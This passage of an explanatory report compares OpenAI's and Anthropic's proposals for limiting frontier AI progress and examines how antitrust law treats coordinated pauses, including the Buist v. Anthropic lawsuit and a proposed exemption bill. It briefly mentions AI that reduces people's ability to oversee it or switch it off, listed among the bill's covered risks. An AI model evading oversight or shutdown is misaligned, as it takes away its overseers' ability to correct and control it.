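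The group still supports several of Amodei's proposals, including embedded evaluators, mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous training. It also thinks the 14-day wait will give companies useful practice. But it would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that pass a danger threshold without better safeguards. Under a threshold, somebody must judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes.

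### Where OpenAI and Anthropic differ on the limit

Pachocki made OpenAI's proposal in an article on 22 November. He called for companies to agree on shared limits for their models and not to pass a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman called the article the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

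The proposal would limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where that threshold would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

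OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4. A better model might give it a one-in-three chance, for a perplexity of 3. Lower scores are better, so a shared limit would be a score that companies promise not to go below.

An outsider could check such a score more easily than a vague claim about intelligence, but every company would need to be scored on the same text, and none could have used that text in training. Perplexity also misses some dangerous improvements, because a company can train an existing model to use tools or pursue long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measures, which could help but would give companies more to disagree about.

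Anthropic's proposals differ in three main ways:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How capable AI becomes relative to people | Models that pass danger thresholds without better safeguards, and how soon companies use new models to improve later ones |
| How to measure it | Perplexity and other scores | Risk assessments, outside tests and a waiting period in days |
| Who should act | Laboratories agree on shared limits, while society decides how far AI should exceed people | Legislation, with a government power to block training or release |

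OpenAI and Anthropic have partly swapped positions since June. OpenAI said then that governments had to set the rules, but it now wants laboratories to agree on limits among themselves. Anthropic first asked laboratories to coordinate and now puts more emphasis on legislation. Neither has abandoned its earlier view, since Altman also asked the UN Security Council in September for shared international standards, and Anthropic has acted without waiting for a law.

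Both proposals would make companies prove that their safety work has kept up before they build a much more capable model, but a company could follow one rule and break the other. A company that immediately used every new model to build the next would violate Anthropic's waiting period even if it stayed within OpenAI's perplexity limit, and one that waited 90 days each time could still exceed OpenAI's limit.

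The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to his employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one. Without a common rule, an evaluator inside each company could confirm only that the company was keeping its own promises, and its rivals might still believe it was racing.

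## Competition law and agreements on safety

If OpenAI persuaded every frontier developer to accept the same limit on their models, the companies might break the law by agreeing to it. Under American competition law, usually called antitrust law, an agreement between rivals to hold back their products is one of the most suspect they can make.

### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A company can violate section 1 only by agreeing with somebody else, so Anthropic doesn't violate it if it decides by itself to delay a model.

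An agreement doesn't have to be written or signed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual that describes a criminal conspiracy between competitors as an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds". According to the manual, the agreement itself is the offence, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone acted on it.

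Rivals may also watch one another and adapt without agreeing to anything. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court case, for the rule that such unspoken coordination doesn't violate section 1. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could therefore slow down lawfully if each did so only because it saw the other slowing down.

The distinction is harder to draw when companies announce their conditions in public. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". This describes one company's own plans if nobody replies, but it starts to look like an offer if a rival accepts. OpenAI's charter is similarly ambiguous, because OpenAI could on its own stop competing with a safety-conscious rival but would presumably need the rival's consent to start assisting it.

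Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without hearing any justification, because these almost always hurt customers. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are the usual examples.

An agreement to restrict output can raise profits even if nobody mentions prices. Suppose four AI companies that each release a new model every six months agree to release one a year instead. Each saves the cost of a training run, and customers keep paying because no competitor offers anything better. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to the others. The companies would save just as much if they had agreed to the delay purely for safety, so a court would find it hard to tell whether their motive was safety or profit.

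A friendly administration can't remove the antitrust risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue as well as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, and those who win receive three times their losses. If an illegal slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, the companies would owe $360 million for $120 million in losses.

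### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. AI companies make a similar argument about their own race. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the society's defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

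The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges couldn't make an exception for an industry where competition seemed dangerous. Companies may argue that an agreement makes a market work better, but not that the market would be safer with less competition. This limit applies even under the rule of reason, so a joint pause wouldn't be lawful just because it avoided *per se* treatment.

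A pause that begins only when a model fails a dangerous-capability test would be much narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered simple projects as well as risky ones. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) adds that a court might be more sympathetic because AI risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But the Court objected mainly to the kind of argument the engineers made, and these differences don't answer that objection.

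Another possible defence comes from a 1984 case about televised college football. The Supreme Court declined to apply the *per se* rule because teams must agree on some rules to offer a competition at all, but it still struck down the television restrictions. AI companies already sell competing models without such an agreement, so they would struggle to show that a pause is necessary to their product. They could more plausibly defend a common safety test, which would help customers compare models.

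European Union law seems to offer a similar opening for joint research. According to a 2023 European Commission regulation quoted by Felstead, consumers are expected to benefit from research cooperation through new products, quicker launches or lower prices. Joint work on safety techniques might bring some of these benefits, but a pause would delay launches on purpose.

### Four ways to pause together

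Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the most developed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models and doesn't publish related research.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar models.
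4. Researchers investigate the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes companies follow these steps. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
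| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the companies use | Significant, but easier to defend |
| Formal agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, with possible *per se* condemnation |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

Under the shared-auditor version, companies sign nothing with one another, but each promises the auditor that it will pause if another company's model fails a test, so one company's failure reduces another's output. Courts can infer an agreement between rivals from separate contracts with a middleman if each rival signed because it expected the others to. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor using objective tests would at least give the companies an argument that the rule of reason should apply.

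METR's work inside Anthropic doesn't raise this problem, because Anthropic hasn't promised to stop when another company's model fails a test. If OpenAI and Google let in the same evaluators, and all three companies promised to pause when the evaluators told them to, the arrangement would be much closer to a shared auditor.

The features that make a pause reliable also help to prove that the companies had an agreement. A written commitment records its terms. Notices about failed tests show that the companies discussed holding back products, and verification shows that each was relying on the others. A penalty for leaving suggests that they considered the promise binding.

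Companies can't simply drop these features. In Han and colleagues' models, some developers sign agreements and then rush if punishing them is too burdensome, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, slow detection can make pacing collapse. An agreement without these features carries the least legal risk, but it also gives a company the least reason to trust its rivals. Felstead points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused.

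OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their most advanced work in autumn 2026, but neither made its delay conditional on the other's, so the delays carry little legal risk.

A law requiring companies to pause would solve most of the legal problem. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Informal government approval wouldn't be enough. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that federal officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme to support petrol prices gave the oil companies involved no immunity. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to audits, which don't restrict output. If they used their regular meetings on safety standards to coordinate release dates, the government's support for those meetings probably wouldn't protect them.

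### Cooperation short of a pause

Most safety cooperation is easier to defend than a pause, because sharing test methods or accident reports doesn't reduce what anyone sells. But an agreement meant to support safety can still be illegal. In Felstead's example, two laboratories would be fixing prices if they agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price, even if they did so to keep paying for safety research.

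Companies might also want to give the government more time to examine their models. A recent executive order asked for a voluntary 30-day review before release. A company that allowed more than 30 days on its own could lose customers to faster rivals, and Just Security argues that antitrust fears would probably stop companies from agreeing on a longer review.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos model, has attracted antitrust criticism. Madhavi Singh argues on the competition policy site ProMarket that more than 40 powerful companies are sharing sensitive information while others are shut out. For instance, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike are members, but many of their smaller competitors are not.

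The members' head start is a competitive advantage, but not obviously an illegal one. A single supplier can usually choose its customers. Proving an illegal boycott would require evidence that the partners had agreed with Anthropic or one another to keep competitors out. Singh's concern about information sharing is stronger, since the partners exchange information directly. She suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed collaboration. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance to medical suppliers working together on protective equipment.

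### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paid subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

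Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

The plaintiffs also use the companies' discussion of antitrust law against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that for several weeks OpenAI had been working with two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without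 a waiver as proof of intent.

The public replies are weak evidence of an agreement to slow down, because Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea without promising to delay anything. Asking for a waiver doesn't prove much either, since a careful company would ask whether its plans were legal before carrying them out. Lehane's statement could be more damaging because it shows private contact before the essay appeared. But "working with" rivals could mean sharing safety research, and the plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies discussed how fast to develop or release models.

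The case is weakest on harm. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown *would* reduce the value of subscriptions, but to win damages, private plaintiffs must show that they have already lost something. Six days is very little time for an agreement to have given subscribers a worse model. They could seek an injunction over a threatened loss, but would still need to show an agreement.

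Anthropic's later decision to delay pretraining gives them a more concrete slowdown to point to. But they would have to show that the agreement caused the delay, and Anthropic says it delayed to improve security and alignment. They would also have to estimate how good Anthropic's next model would otherwise have been, and when subscribers would have received it.

The plaintiffs don't dispute that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object to such agreements, but not to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This distinction makes legal sense because companies may usually lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The case had no reported ruling by early December 2026.

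### The cybersecurity precedent

American companies once had similar fears about sharing information on cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Companies then knew how federal agencies would enforce the law, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Under the act, companies don't violate antitrust law by sharing certain cybersecurity information or helping one another use it.

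Just Security argues that the statute may have changed little about what was legal but made companies far more certain about it. Certainty is especially useful to researchers who find an urgent problem and can't wait for lawyers to study it. But statutory protection can expire. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February 2026 Congress extended the 2015 law only until the end of September.

AI companies have less official guidance than companies did in 2014. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and in February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. An older statute on joint research gives qualifying projects rule-of-reason treatment and limits damages to actual losses, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions tied to a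 specific danger, provided they are temporary and open to review.

### The proposed exemption

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that goes further than the cybersecurity law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help one another with six kinds of AI risk:

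- theft, copying or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in ways likely to cause one of these dangers
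- unauthorised access that could cause one of these dangers, or that serves one of the four countries.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI in order to reduce these risks. The 2014 guidance and the 2015 statute offer no precedent for that:

| | 2014 guidance | 2015 statute | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies may do | Share information on cyber threats | Share such information and help one another | Share information and help one another with six AI risks |
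| Protection from private lawsuits | No | Yes | Yes, if companies prove their purpose |
| Joint delays | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, after notice to the Justice Department |

Under the bill, companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction before starting a joint delay. They wouldn't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay. The notice would be kept secret from the public. That might be necessary if it described how to misuse a model, but customers might never learn that a release was late because companies had agreed to delay it.

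If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill allows only an "insubstantial part" of the action to have another purpose. This would protect consumers from a cartel posing as a safety project. But a real pause also saves money on training and might protect a company from bad publicity, so plaintiffs could argue that safety wasn't its only purpose. Even a company that met the bill's requirements could have to spend years in court proving that it had.

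The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a well-intentioned delay that would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, the department might argue that a long American pause would let a Chinese developer release a more dangerous model first.

The Just Security article, written by people who helped to shape the bill, says these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The bill states that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but it doesn't say the same about its protection for joint delays. If several cloud suppliers agreed not to train models for a developer that refused to pause, they might argue that they were "limiting" the training of dangerous AI. A court could reject that argument, but clearer wording would settle whether companies may jointly punish an outsider.

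The bill would legalise only some kinds of pacing. A shared limit on self-improving AI would probably qualify if the companies could link it to a loss of human control. An agreement to give workers more time to adapt to automation would not, because job losses aren't among the six risks.

The sponsors have promoted the bill mainly as a defence against China. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) puts distillation in its headline and lists Google and the Future of Life Institute among the supporters. Support from both a frontier developer and one of the industry's harshest graders suggests that the bill's appeal extends beyond large companies.

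The bill has made little visible progress since July. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. House, 2026), and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists no Senate action beyond introduction. Supporters have also tried to attach an exemption to other legislation. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* contains a similar proposal from Representative Bob Latta. Gold (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at an earlier stage of negotiations.

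### Who wants a waiver

Amodei asked the government only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and officials would not have to attend those conversations. When Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait, he was talking about starting safety work, so he and Amodei disagree less than it seems. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on capability is much closer to a formal pausing agreement, and Altman's assurance doesn't show that such limits would be legal.

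On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, since an exemption could let companies act while Congress debates a law. But a company that got the exemption first would have less need for the law and could help write the limits itself.

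By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' efforts "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown as well as the conversations in Amodei's essay. A slowdown by itself is an odd way to keep competitors out, because it gives smaller developers time to catch up. The charge is more convincing if the leaders also want rules that make it harder to enter the market, or if they use the slowdown to save money while customers have no better choice.

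Critics of corporate monopolies are also suspicious of the request for an exemption from competition law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse", though it proposes a way to structure safety talks between companies.

Many antitrust specialists think existing law leaves enough room for legitimate cooperation. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked an invited panel of experts about this. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

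These experts may not be as confident about a pause. One who rejected an exemption preferred government regulation because developers had shown that they wouldn't protect the public by themselves. Another cited the engineers' case as a reason why agencies might not be allowed to accept less competition in exchange for more safety. On that view, guidance could reassure companies that share test results, but it couldn't legalize an agreement to hold back models.

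Ferguson may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. He dissented when the FTC voted in 2024 to withdraw the old collaboration guidelines. The agencies could issue new guidelines on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead recommends. Companies could also ask the agencies for a letter about a specific plan, but neither the guidelines nor a letter would stop another group of subscribers from suing.
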